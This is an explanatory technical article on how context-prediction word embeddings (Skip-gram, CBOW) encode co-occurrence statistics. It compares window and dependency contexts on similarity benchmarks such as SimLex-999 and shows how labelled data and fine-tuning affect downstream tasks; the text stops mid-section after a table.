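# Why Word Embeddings Trained to Predict Context Miss What a Task Needs, and How Supervised Fine-Tuning Changes Them

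## How Skip-gram and CBOW learn word vectors, and what the vectors record

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, usually 50 to 1,000 of them, that represents a word in a computer model. Programs that process language need such a representation because spelling reveals little about how words are related. Nothing in the letters of "cup", for example, connects it with "mug". Many older systems numbered the words in their vocabulary, but Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that these index numbers don't show which words are similar. Word vectors do, because a training program reads a large body of text, called a corpus, and adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. The finished vectors then serve as input to another system, such as one that sorts film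 reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Researchers call that system's job the downstream task.

Skip-gram and CBOW (continuous bag of words), two widely used methods, learn a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. This training needs only text, not labels, so the vectors are easy to produce, but it uses no information about the task. Each vector records which words usually occur near its word, and a task may need something else. For example, "good" and "bad" occur near much the same words, yet a program that grades reviews has to tell them apart.

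To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where the dot product a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out. Qi, Bagheri and colleagues (2024), in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, chose the cosine over ordinary distance because earlier work on word vectors had got better results with it.

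The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, a claim now known as the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth expressed the idea in 1957 in a line that surveys such as *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) still quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". A word's context is whatever the training method counts as occurring with it, usually the few words on either side, though some methods use grammatical relations instead. Its habitual context is the set of contexts it occurs with more often than chance across the whole corpus. The hypothesis does not specify which kind of similarity in meaning the contexts reveal, and this causes most of the difficulties with "good" and "bad".

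### Two prediction games

Mikolov and several colleagues at Google published both methods in 2013 and released them in a program called word2vec. Skip-gram goes through the corpus one word at a time and tries to predict the neighbours of each. In "it was a very good movie", with a window of two words on either side, the word "good" yields the training pairs (good, a), (good, very) and (good, movie). For a corpus of T words w_1, …, w_T and a window of m words, the method maximises the average

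(1/T) Σ_t Σ_j log p(w_{t+j} | w_t), with j running from −m to m and skipping 0.

The probability of a context c given a word w comes from their vectors:

p(c | w) = exp(v_w · v_c) / Σ_{c′} exp(v_w · v_{c′})

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word (v_w) and one for when it is a neighbour (v_c). In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) suggest a reason for using two vectors. The word "dog" rarely occurs next to itself, so the model should give that pair a low score. If each word had only one vector, the score would be the dot product of that vector with itself, which can't be negative. After training, most users keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

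CBOW turns the prediction round. It averages the vectors of the surrounding words into a single vector h and predicts the middle word from that:

h = (1/2m) Σ_j v(w_{t+j}), and the method maximises log p(w_t | h).

Because h is an average, the order of the surrounding words doesn't matter, which is why CBOW's name includes "bag of words". Mikolov and colleagues got their best results with four words on each side. They also compared the two methods on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "Norway" as "Athens" does to "Greece", or to "tough" as "greater" does to "great". Both methods used vectors of 640 numbers and the same 320 million words of training text. Skip-gram's accuracy was 55% on questions about facts and meanings, compared with 24% for CBOW. CBOW was slightly more accurate on questions about grammatical forms, 64% to 59%. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for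 Machine Translation* (2013) reports that Skip-gram gives better vectors when training text is scarce.

### Negative sampling, and one update

The formula for p(c | w) is too slow to use as it stands. Each training step would have to sum over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with an easier problem, negative sampling: given a word and a context, decide whether the pair came from the corpus or from a random draw. For every observed pair (w, c) the program draws k random contexts n_1, …, n_k, the negatives, and tries to reduce the loss

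L = −log σ(v_w · v_c) − Σ_i log σ(−v_w · v_{n_i})

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They recommended 5 to 20 negatives for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. The draws follow word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a somewhat better chance than their frequency alone would.

The negative examples are necessary because, as Goldberg and Levy observe, the program could otherwise make all vectors identical and long enough for every dot product to reach about 40. It would then assign every pair a probability of almost 1 without having learned anything.

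To see what one update does, suppose each vector has only two numbers, k is 1, and the program has reached "good" in "a good movie". The word vector of "good" is (0.20, 0.10), and the context vector of "movie" is (0.30, −0.10). The randomly drawn word is "piston", whose context vector is (0.10, 0.40).

1. The dot products are 0.05 for good–movie and 0.06 for good–piston. The function σ turns them into probabilities of 0.512 and 0.515, so the model rates each pair as about equally likely to be real or random.
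2. The correct answers are 1 and 0. The errors are therefore 0.488 and −0.515.
3. Each vector moves along its partner's vector, by the error times a small learning rate. With a rate of 0.1 the change to "good" is 0.1 × [0.488 × (0.30, −0.10) − 0.515 × (0.10, 0.40)], about (0.009, −0.025), which takes it to (0.209, 0.075).
4. The context vector of "movie" moves a little towards the old vector of "good", and that of "piston" a little away from it. The two dot products are now 0.058 and 0.048.

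The program repeats this for every pair in the corpus. (A learning rate of 0.1 makes the movement easy to see; Mikolov's team started at 0.025 and gradually reduced it towards zero.) When the program reaches "a bad movie", the vector of "bad" moves towards the same context vector of "movie" that the vector of "good" just moved towards. In CBOW, the averaged vector h replaces v_w, and all the words in the window share the correction.

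The software has two further settings that affect which words count as context. It picks the window for each word at random between 1 and the maximum, so near neighbours enter the training more often than distant ones. It also randomly discards occurrences of very frequent words, with probability 1 − √(t/f) for a word of frequency f, where t is typically around 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences this way. In the tests by Mikolov and colleagues, with k = 5, discarding these words cut the training time from 38 minutes to 14, and accuracy on analogies was 60%, compared with 59% without it. The program removes the words before it sets the windows. Goldberg and Levy note that the windows therefore reach further into the sentence, which makes the resulting similarities more topical.

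### What the optimum looks like

In February 2014, Goldberg and Levy asked why this training gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings, and answered, "We don't really know." Later that year, they gave part of an answer in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, where they worked out which dot products would minimise the negative-sampling loss if the vectors had enough dimensions to produce any set of dot products.

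The derivation is short. Let n(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, n(w) and n(c) the totals for the word and the context, and N the number of all pairs. Each of the n(w) occurrences of w brings k random draws, and if the draws follow plain word frequency, a share n(c)/N of them will be c. The pair therefore turns up n(w, c) times as a real example and, on average, k · n(w) · n(c)/N times as a negative. Write x for the dot product v_w · v_c. Everything in the objective that depends on x is

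ℓ(x) = n(w, c) log σ(x) + [k · n(w) · n(c)/N] log σ(−x)

and this is largest where its derivative is zero, that is, where

n(w, c) σ(−x) = [k · n(w) · n(c)/N] σ(x).

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, it follows that e^x = n(w, c) · N / (k · n(w) · n(c)). Taking logarithms gives

v_w · v_c = log [ n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two items occur together and how often they would by chance, given their individual frequencies. It is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance predicts, zero for pairs that match chance, and negative for pairs that occur together less often. *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA* (Landgraf and Bellay, 2017) reaches the same formula in one line by showing that the optimal dot product is the log odds that a given pair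 is real rather than randomly drawn. If a pair occurs eight times as often as chance predicts and k is 5, the odds are 8 to 5 and the dot product should be log 1.6, or 0.47.

This is the most exact statement available of what Skip-gram vectors record, and it uses only counts of words and contexts. It also explains the behaviour that puzzled Goldberg and Levy, at least in the limiting case. Suppose two words have the same PMI with every context. Then the difference between their vectors has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector satisfies that, so the two words must have the same vector. For words whose contexts are only similar, the conclusion holds approximately, and *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes the vectors of such words as converging.

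In practice, Skip-gram vectors fall short of the optimum. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions, far too few dimensions for every dot product to take its ideal value. With k = 1, their vectors missed the best attainable value of the objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000. Word pairs that never occur together also have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reach. The PMI result does not fully carry over to CBOW. CBOW learns from the same windows of text, but according to *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), it generally has no target that can be written as a formula.

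How well vectors fit the objective was also a poor predictor of how useful they were. Levy and Goldberg built vectors directly from the PMI table by subtracting log k and setting negative entries to zero. With k = 5, these vectors came within 0.00004% of the optimum and scored 46.6% on the grammatical analogy questions. The best Skip-gram vectors fit the objective much less closely but scored 62.7%. On WordSim353, a standard test that compares cosines with human ratings of word pairs, a compressed version of the table scored best, even though it missed the optimum by about 95%.

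### Good, bad and superb

In an invented example, "good", "bad" and "superb" each occur 100 times with the contexts "movie", "very", "loved" and "hated". The table gives the counts and, in the lower rows, the PMI values, computed with natural logarithms.

| | movie | very | loved | hated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, count | 40 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| bad, count | 40 | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| superb, count | 60 | 5 | 33 | 2 |
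| good, PMI | −0.15 | 0.34 | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| bad, PMI | −0.15 | 0.34 | −0.79 | 0.49 |
| superb, PMI | 0.25 | −1.73 | 0.62 | −1.30 |

We can check the entry for "very" and "good". "Very" accounts for 85 of the 300 pairs, so we would expect it to occur with "good" 28.3 times by chance. The actual count is 40, so the ratio is 1.41 and its logarithm is 0.34.

The PMI rows can stand in for learned vectors because, with k = 1, the shift is zero and each row lists the dot products that the word's vector would have with the four context vectors. Cosines between real vectors would differ somewhat, since they depend on how the context vectors are arranged, but the rows contain the information available to training. *What the Vec?*, a NeurIPS conference paper, takes the same approach, explaining the semantic content of word2vec vectors through interactions between such rows.

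The cosine between "good" and "bad" is about 0.89, while the cosine between "good" and "superb" is about −0.80. The negative value comes mainly from the column for "very", which supplies about 60% of the negative dot product because people say "very good" and "very bad" but seldom "very superb". The cosines therefore reflect how the words are used with "very" more than whether they praise or criticize the film. The cosine between "bad" and "superb" is about −0.78, so by this measure "superb" is slightly closer to "bad" than to "good".

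The minus signs are largely due to the tiny vocabulary. PMI compares each word with the average of all the words in the corpus, and here there are only three. Among thousands of words, most of them unrelated to films or opinions, these three would probably lie closer together. The example is meant to show the order of the cosines.

The table still contains the information needed to tell praise from criticism. Subtracting each word's value for "hated" from its value for "loved" gives 1.92 for "superb", −0.47 for "good" and −1.28 for "bad". This order is correct, and a cut-off at −0.9 separates the two words of praise from "bad". The cosine doesn't reflect this distinction because it adds up all four columns, and the largest entries dominate the sum.

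### Which regularities survive with few dimensions

Four contexts fit into four numbers, but a real corpus has tens of thousands of contexts and each vector has only a few hundred numbers, so training has to drop most of the table. Levy and Goldberg's result did not establish what training keeps. Two papers from 2025 have made good progress towards answering that question.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the negative-sampling loss with a polynomial that approximates it closely while the vectors are small. Training then amounts to compressing a particular table. In the simplest setting, if r is the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences, the entry for a pair is

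M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

For r near 1 this is almost the same as PMI. For a pair that never occurs it stops at −2, where PMI falls without limit. (On the invented counts the table M gives cosines of 0.89 and −0.81, hardly any change.) One can break such a table down into directions, mathematically its eigenvectors. Each is a pattern that gives every word in the vocabulary a positive or negative weight, and each has a strength λ that measures how much of the table it explains. Karkada and colleagues show that training from very small starting values learns these directions one at a time, the strongest first. Direction number i takes a time of roughly

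τ_i = (1/λ_i) ln(λ_i / s_i²)

where s_i is its tiny starting size. Strong patterns appear early and weak ones late. When the vectors have d dimensions, the d strongest patterns get in and the rest do not.

To see what the patterns were, the researchers trained vectors of 200 numbers for the 10,000 most frequent words on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. The strongest pattern picked out first names and surnames, which are common in Wikipedia's biographies. The second picked out words about government, such as "council" and "national", and the third picked out words about place, such as "adjacent" and "road". By around the hundredth, the patterns no longer made obvious sense. The approximation seems close enough to trust. Its vectors scored 65.1% on the standard analogy questions, compared with 68.0% for real word2vec vectors. An ordinary least-squares compression of the PMI table scored only 8.4%,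 because it mainly fitted word pairs that rarely occur together. The proof requires a special weighting of the word pairs, and one step of the argument, about random starting values, is still a conjecture.

The statistics of the corpus alone determine the order in which the model learns patterns. When trained on Wikipedia, it first learns the contrast between biography and geography, which is of little use for grading film reviews.

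The second paper concerns analogies, the best-known feature of word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Nobody trains the vectors to do this. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain it with a simple model of language in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, coded as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. Independent effects multiply, so the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences is a product with one factor for each attribute. The logarithm in PMI turns this product into a sum, and the best vectors then depend additively on the attributes. Changing "masculine" to "feminine" therefore shifts the vector by the same amount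 whatever the word's other attributes are, which is what the analogy calculation needs.

The model also fits an odd earlier experimental finding that the analogy between "king" and "queen" survives when researchers delete every pair of a masculine word and its feminine counterpart from the training data. Gender shows up in the contexts of so many other words that the missing pairs barely matter. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, where accuracy fell minimally. They call the model a great simplification, and it does not fit words with several senses, such as "bank", well.

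For "good" and "bad" the model has a consequence that one can put in a formula. Take its simplest case, in which both values of every attribute are equally common. Attribute i then enters a word's vector with a weight of √γ_i, where γ_i measures how strongly the attribute affects contexts. Two words that differ in attribute i alone have a cosine of

1 − 2γ_i / (γ_1 + γ_2 + …).

Suppose there are nine attributes with γ = 0.5 and a tenth, favourable versus unfavourable, with γ = 0.1. Two words that have opposite values for the tenth attribute and agree on the rest have a cosine of 1 − 0.2/4.6, or about 0.96. If the vectors have room for only nine attributes, the tenth drops out and the two words have identical vectors.

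### Missing information and outvoted information

The case against using such vectors unaltered now runs as follows.

1. The loss falls only when the vectors get better at predicting contexts. No other property of a word affects it.
2. Words with the same contexts therefore get nearly the same vector, whatever else distinguishes them.
3. A task may depend on a difference that contexts show only weakly, as the choice between "good" and "bad" does when a program grades reviews.
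4. Labelled data, meaning examples that carry the right answer for the task, can supply the difference or make more of it.

The fourth step covers two situations that are easy to confuse because the cosine between "good" and "bad" is high in both. In the first, the vectors lack the information that distinguishes the words, either because the words appear in the same contexts or because the pattern that separates them was too weak to be captured in the available dimensions. No program can then recover the difference from the vectors, however many labelled examples it has. In the second, the vectors contain the information, but it has little effect on the cosine, as in the invented example, where the difference between two columns gave the right answer. A classifier can learn from labelled examples which numbers to use, without any change to the vectors.

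The second situation seems to be common. Mikolov and colleagues noted in 2013 that, in languages where nouns take many endings, searching only part of the vector space can find words that share an ending. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) examines the situation at length. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple supervised classifier, used Polish word vectors to predict every grammatical and sound-related feature under study with good accuracy, while unsupervised analysis of the same vectors did not reveal those features. The classifier was tested on each word after training only on the others, so memorised answers do not explain its accuracy. To find out how both results could be true, the study ranked the directions in the vectors by how much the words vary along them, then gave the classifier increasing numbers of these directions, from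 the first 2 to all 300. Accuracy was lower with word2vec than with fastText, a related method that also uses the letters inside words.

A high cosine between two words' vectors is weak evidence that a task model will confuse the words. It means the words share the patterns that dominate the corpus, but the vectors may also hold the difference the task needs. Testing for that difference requires labeled examples.

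Someone with labelled data can either freeze the word vectors or fine-tune them. Frozen vectors stay fixed while the task model trains on top of them, so the labels affect only how the model uses the vectors. That can be enough when the vectors contain the information the task needs but other information outweighs it. With fine-tuning, each labelled example adjusts the vectors of the words in it as well as the model's own parameters. Fine-tuning can therefore add information that a word's original contexts lacked, but only for words that occur in the labelled examples. If no labelled review contains "superb", its vector stays as the original training left it, even as "good" and "bad" move apart.

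## Nearby words or grammatical relations as context

Changing the contexts also changes what word vectors record, and it requires no labels. Skip-gram works whether the context is a neighbouring word, a grammatical relation or the effect that a text gives for a cause. Each kind of context produces a different PMI table, so the choice of context affects which words have similar vectors.

Levy and Goldberg tested this in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (2014) by training Skip-gram on English Wikipedia with the same negative-sampling loss and changing only the contexts. Two sets of vectors used windows, one with five words on either side and the other with two. For the third set, they ran a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, and used each word's grammatical relations as its contexts. The vocabulary had about 175,000 words, but there were more than 900,000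 different grammatical contexts because each one combines a word with a type of relation. The vectors had 300 dimensions, and 600-dimensional vectors showed similar trends.

### The contexts of "discovers"

Levy and Goldberg explain the difference with the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". The table lists the contexts that each method extracts from it.

| Word | Window of two words | Grammatical relations |
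|---|---|---|
| Australian | scientist, discovers | modifies "scientist" |
| scientist | Australian, discovers, star | has modifier "Australian"; subject of "discovers" |
| discovers | Australian, scientist, star, with | has subject "scientist"; has object "star"; has "telescope" attached by "with" |
| star | scientist, discovers, with, telescope | object of "discovers" |
| telescope | star, with | attached to "discovers" by "with" |

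For "discovers", the window leaves out "telescope", the instrument of the discovery, because it is three words away. It includes "Australian", which describes the scientist and has little to do with discovering. A window of five would include "telescope", but in longer sentences it would also include more words with no direct connection to the verb. The parser finds connected words at any distance. Levy and Goldberg merged prepositions into the relations, so "with" is part of the link between "discovers" and "telescope" and has no contexts of its own in the grammatical version.

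The relation labels matter as much as the choice of words. In the window version, "scientist" and "star" share the context "discovers", which draws their vectors together. In the grammatical version, "subject of discovers" and "object of discovers" are separate contexts with separate vectors, so "scientist" and "star" share no context in this sentence. "Astronomer" would share contexts with "scientist", since astronomers also discover things.

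### Hogwarts, Florida and Turing

Levy and Goldberg then looked up the five words with the highest cosine to each of several target words.

| Target | Window of five | Window of two | Grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | Dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, Malfoy, Snape | Evernight, Sunnydale, garderobe, Blandings, Collinwood | Sunnydale, Collinwood, CalArts, Greendale, Millfield |
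| Florida | Gainesville, Fla, Jacksonville, Tampa, Lauderdale | Fla, Alabama, Gainesville, Tallahassee, Texas | Texas, Louisiana, Georgia, California, Carolina |
| Turing | nondeterministic, non-deterministic, computability, deterministic, finite-state | non-deterministic, finite-state, nondeterministic, Buchi, primality | Pauling, Hotelling, Heting, Lessing, Hamming |

With the wide window, the neighbours of Hogwarts, the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, are characters and other words from those books. With grammatical relations, they are other schools, real and fictional. Florida's neighbours change from its own cities to other American states, and the window of two gives a mixture of both. Turing's neighbours change from terms in the theory of computation to the surnames of other scientists. All five surnames end in "-ing", which Levy and Goldberg suspect is due to part-of-speech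 tagging errors. Further down the list, they found more mathematicians whose names don't have that ending.

For many words the choice made little difference. Batman's neighbours, for example, were other comic-book characters under all three settings.

The context vectors suggest why the words had these neighbours. Levy and Goldberg kept these vectors after training and looked for the contexts with the highest dot product with each target word. For Hogwarts, these came from phrases such as "students at" and "educated at", which other schools share. For Turing, they were nouns that follow the name, such as "machine", "test" and "theorem". For Batman, they came from conjunctions such as "and" that join the name to Superman and Spider-Man. Subjects and objects of verbs, which one might expect to matter most, did not appear at the top of the lists, but conjunctions often did. Levy and Goldberg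 think this may explain much of the result, because people tend to join words of the same kind, as in "singing and dancing".

### Ranking similar words above associated ones

Psychologists call words similar if they name things of the same kind, like "cup" and "mug", and associated if they name things that go together, like "cup" and "coffee". Florida is similar to Texas and associated with Tampa. To test whether their few examples reflected a general pattern, Levy and Goldberg used WordSim-353, a set of word pairs that other researchers had already sorted into similar and associated ones. They ranked the pairs by cosine and measured how well each set of vectors placed the similar pairs above the associated ones. Vectors trained on grammatical relations did best, followed by those trained with a window of two and then those with a window of five. The order was much the same on a second collection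 of word pairs, from a psychology experiment by Chiarello and colleagues. The order reversed when the task was to rank associated pairs first.

Levy and Goldberg published these results as curves. MacAvaney and Zeldes (2018), in *A Deeper Look into Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, repeated the test and reported numerical scores. They trained on 4.3 billion words of Wikipedia and compared four window-based models with ten versions of grammatical contexts, which differed in grammatical scheme and label detail. Their score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every similar pair ranks above every associated pair.

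On WordSim-353, the grammatical versions scored between 0.786 and 0.823, and the window models between 0.615 and 0.701. A random order would score about 0.38, since 90 of the 237 pairs were similar, so the window vectors did separate similar pairs from merely associated ones to some extent. On the Chiarello pairs, the grammatical versions scored between 0.711 and 0.792, and the window models between 0.456 and 0.543. A random order would score about 0.50 there, since half the pairs were similar, so a high cosine between two window-based vectors gave almost no indication of whether the words were similar or merely associated.

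Levy and Goldberg report in a footnote that vectors trained on grammatical contexts did "dramatically worse" than window-based ones on analogies. They give no figures or explanation, but the neighbours of Florida suggest a reason. Many analogy questions concern associated words, such as a capital and its country. To get from "Greece" to "Athens" by adding and subtracting vectors, the vector for "Athens" has to contain something specifically Greek. Training on grammatical relations groups cities with cities and countries with countries, and probably leaves less of that information in the vectors.

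### SimLex-999

WordSim-353 is a poor test of similarity. Annotators rated word pairs for similarity from 0 to 10, but their instructions defined 10 as "very closely related" and counted opposites as similar. They gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8, more than "car" and "train", so a model that correctly treated coffee and cups as different kinds of thing would score lower.

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a test of 999 word pairs, to correct this. They drew 900 pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, so the words in each pair are associated to some degree. They made the other 99 by recombining words at random. The test has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. Five hundred paid native English speakers rated the pairs using sliders, with about 50 people rating each pair. The researchers introduced similarity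 to the raters through synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", and warned them that "car" and "tyre" are related but not similar.

The instructions made a large difference to the ratings. The SimLex-999 website gives scores out of 10 for two pairs that appear in both tests. "Coast" and "shore" score 9.00 in SimLex-999 and 9.10 in WordSim-353, while "clothes" and "closet" score 1.96 in SimLex-999 and 8.00 in WordSim-353. Hill and colleagues also asked 100 more people to rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the new instructions, and the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Opposites score low in SimLex-999, with 0.60 for "smart" and "dumb" and 1.38 for "leave" and "enter".

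A model's score on SimLex-999 is the Spearman correlation between its cosines and the human ratings, which is 1 if both rank the word pairs in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The models that Hill and colleagues tested scored between 0.098 and 0.414, while the average correlation between two human raters was 0.67. Models trained on Wikipedia, including word2vec, all scored higher on WordSim-353 and on MEN, a larger test of relatedness, than on SimLex-999.

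Association seems to be the main cause of the low scores. When Hill and colleagues restricted the test to the 333 most strongly associated pairs, every model they compared did worse. These pairs range from "shrink" and "grow", rated 0.23, to "vanish" and "disappear", rated 9.80, so a model has to separate the similar pairs from the rest even though the words in every pair often occur together. Association does not account for everything. The lowest-scoring model also did badly on MEN, where a preference for association should have helped, so its use of whole documents as context, in addition to nearby words, does not seem to fully explain its result.

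Hill and colleagues then tested the common beliefs that grammatical relations and smaller windows both help vectors capture similarity. Levy and Goldberg's grammatical vectors did beat window-based vectors trained on the same corpus. Their advantage was relatively large on the 333 associated pairs, as expected if they distinguish similarity from association. Reducing the window from ten words to two, however, barely improved Skip-gram's score. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of co-occurrence counts, did slightly better with the larger window. Small windows helped with adjectives and verbs, but not clearly with nouns, which make up two thirds of the test.

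This is consistent with the ranking test, in which a window of two beat a window of five. That test measures only whether similar pairs rank above associated ones. SimLex-999 also measures whether a model ranks the similar pairs correctly among themselves, and a narrower window may not help much with that.

### Different contexts for different kinds of word

Later results make the advantage of grammatical contexts on SimLex-999 look less certain. MacAvaney and Zeldes found that the grammatical versions scored between 0.370 and 0.402 and the window models between 0.264 and 0.324, a statistically significant difference. But their plain Skip-gram model scored only 0.264, while the SimLex-999 website lists 0.37 for a Skip-gram model trained on a billion words of Wikipedia, less than a quarter as much text as they used. Some of the gap between the grammatical and window models may therefore come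 from the training settings.

Vulić, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Selection of Context Configurations for Improved Class-Specific Word Representations*, started from a stronger window model. They used a development set to choose a window of two words on each side, and in one experiment trained on 8 billion words. Windows and the full set of grammatical relations then had the same overall correlation, 0.464. Windows were better for adjectives and slightly better for nouns, while grammatical relations were clearly better for verbs.

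They suspected that some relations help with one class of word and are useless for another. They thought the distributional hypothesis could be split into narrower claims, such as that two adjectives are similar if they modify similar nouns. When they trained Skip-gram on that relation alone, the correlation was 0.479 for adjectives and 0.058 for verbs. They then searched for the best combination for each class, starting with all the promising relations, removing them one at a time and keeping the combinations that improved the score. For adjectives, the search selected the nouns they modify and the words they are joined to by conjunctions. The table shows how the combinations did on the larger corpus.

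| Contexts | Adjectives | Verbs | Nouns | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of two | 0.604 | 0.307 | 0.501 | 0.464 |
| All grammatical relations | 0.574 | 0.389 | 0.492 | 0.464 |
| Relations chosen for adjectives | 0.671 | 0.348 | 0.504 | 0.449 |
| Relations chosen for verbs | 0.392 | 0.455 | 0.478 | 0.448 |
| Relations chosen for nouns | 0.581 | 0.327 | 0.535 | 0.489 |
| Relations chosen for all pairs | 0.616 | 0.402 | 0.519 | 0.506 |

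The grammatical relations chosen for verbs did much worse on adjectives than an ordinary window did. The combination chosen for all word pairs had the best overall score, but within each word class, the combination chosen for that class did better. So even when similarity is the only goal, the best definition of context depends on the class of word.

The search was partly supervised, because Vulić and colleagues chose the relations by how well the resulting embeddings correlated with human ratings on part of SimLex-999. The ratings affected which contexts skip-gram trained on, but skip-gram never received the ratings. This is a limited way of using labelled data to improve the embeddings, and it needs very few labels because the search makes only a handful of yes-or-no choices.

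### SimLex-999 scores since 2014

Newer models have closed the gap to human raters. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven text-embedding models, which turn whole sentences or passages into single vectors. Most did better when the word came with a short prompt, such as "meaning:" before it. voyage-3's correlation rose from −0.071 for single words to 0.587 with a prompt, so a low score can result from an unfamiliar form of input or a poor representation of the word.

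In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with LLaMA3-70B, a large language model trained to predict the next piece of text. They gave it example descriptions paired with the words they describe, then a new description, and took the vector the model formed while predicting the matching word. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, nearly the same instructions as the human raters and asked it for a number rather than extracting a vector.

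| Method | Correlation with SimLex-999 |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram, a billion words of Wikipedia | 0.37 |
| LexVec, the best static word vectors in Ranjan's comparison | 0.48 |
| Skip-gram with relations chosen by Vulić and colleagues | 0.506 |
| Best text-embedding model, with a prompt | 0.692 |
| LLaMA3-70B, vectors from descriptions | 0.776 |
| One human rater against the average of the others | 0.78 |
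| GPT-4, asked for ratings | 0.86 |

The human figure in the table is higher than the 2014 figure of 0.67 because it compares each person with the average of the other raters, which is less noisy than one other person's ratings. It is the fairer standard here, since models are also compared with average ratings. GPT-4 scores well above it, but its training data may have included some of the ratings, which have been freely available online for years. GPT-4 also scored 0.81 on SimVerb-3500, a similar test with 3,500 pairs of verbs, though those ratings were public as well.

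The LLaMA result is the most direct evidence of what training on text can achieve. In the same comparison, fastText vectors scored 0.464. Both models learned by predicting text, so prediction does not in itself prevent a model from distinguishing similarity from association. The comparison is uneven because Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA a description of each concept, which states what kind of thing the word names, but gave fastText only the word. Even so, the low scores of 2014 reflect the small windows, single fixed vectors and simple training of the models at the time more than any general limit on learning from text.

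### Effects on downstream tasks

A better SimLex-999 score matters only if some system needs similarity. Hill and colleagues expected similarity to help with thesauruses and machine translation, and association to help with sorting texts by topic. In 2016, Melamud and colleagues compared windows, grammatical relations and substitute words (words that could fill the same gap in a sentence) as types of context. They tested both the vectors themselves (intrinsic tests) and systems that used them (extrinsic tests). According to Vulić and colleagues' summary, the best type of context depended largely on the task, and grammatical relations did well on similarity.

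MacAvaney and Zeldes tested their fourteen sets of vectors on two downstream tasks. Question classification means deciding what type of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a number. Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The researchers ran each task first with the vectors frozen, then with fine-tuning. The results below average their published scores over the ten grammatical versions and over the four window models.

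| Task and setting | Grammatical relations | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Question classification, frozen (accuracy) | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Question classification, fine-tuned (accuracy) | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Named entities, frozen (F1) | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| Named entities, fine-tuned (F1) | 88.5% | 89.2% |

F1 combines the share of names that the program finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Grammatical relations were better for classifying questions, and windows were better for finding names. Both differences are small, about 1.3 percentage points with frozen vectors, although the same vectors had differed widely on the ranking test. Neither task seems to depend much on telling similar words from associated ones. The task model, a neural network with its own parameters, may also have found the information it needed in either kind of vector.

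Fine-tuning raised the average for both kinds of vector and roughly halved the differences between them. The vectors that started out worst generally gained most. CBOW with a window of five, for example, improved by 2.6 points on question classification. Labelled data partly made up for an unsuitable choice of context, but for questions the best fine-tuned score still came from vectors trained on grammatical relations, and for names it came from a window model. MacAvaney and Zeldes concluded that the starting vectors still matter to an extent.

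Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into themes, such as "baseball, field, audience, win". In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, they ran 17 models on nine collections and scored the words in each theme for similarity and for relatedness, by which they mean the association between things with different roles in one scene. Models that rely on words occurring in the same documents tended towards relatedness, while models that group words by their vectors often tended towards similarity, though they varied a great deal.

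They then used both scores together to predict how well each model did on three tasks. Similarity and relatedness had opposite effects every time:

| Task | Coefficient for similarity | Coefficient for relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning documents to categories | −1.01 | +1.31 |
| Finding documents of the same category | −0.88 | +1.37 |
| Finding the same documents for synonyms | +0.34 | −0.19 |

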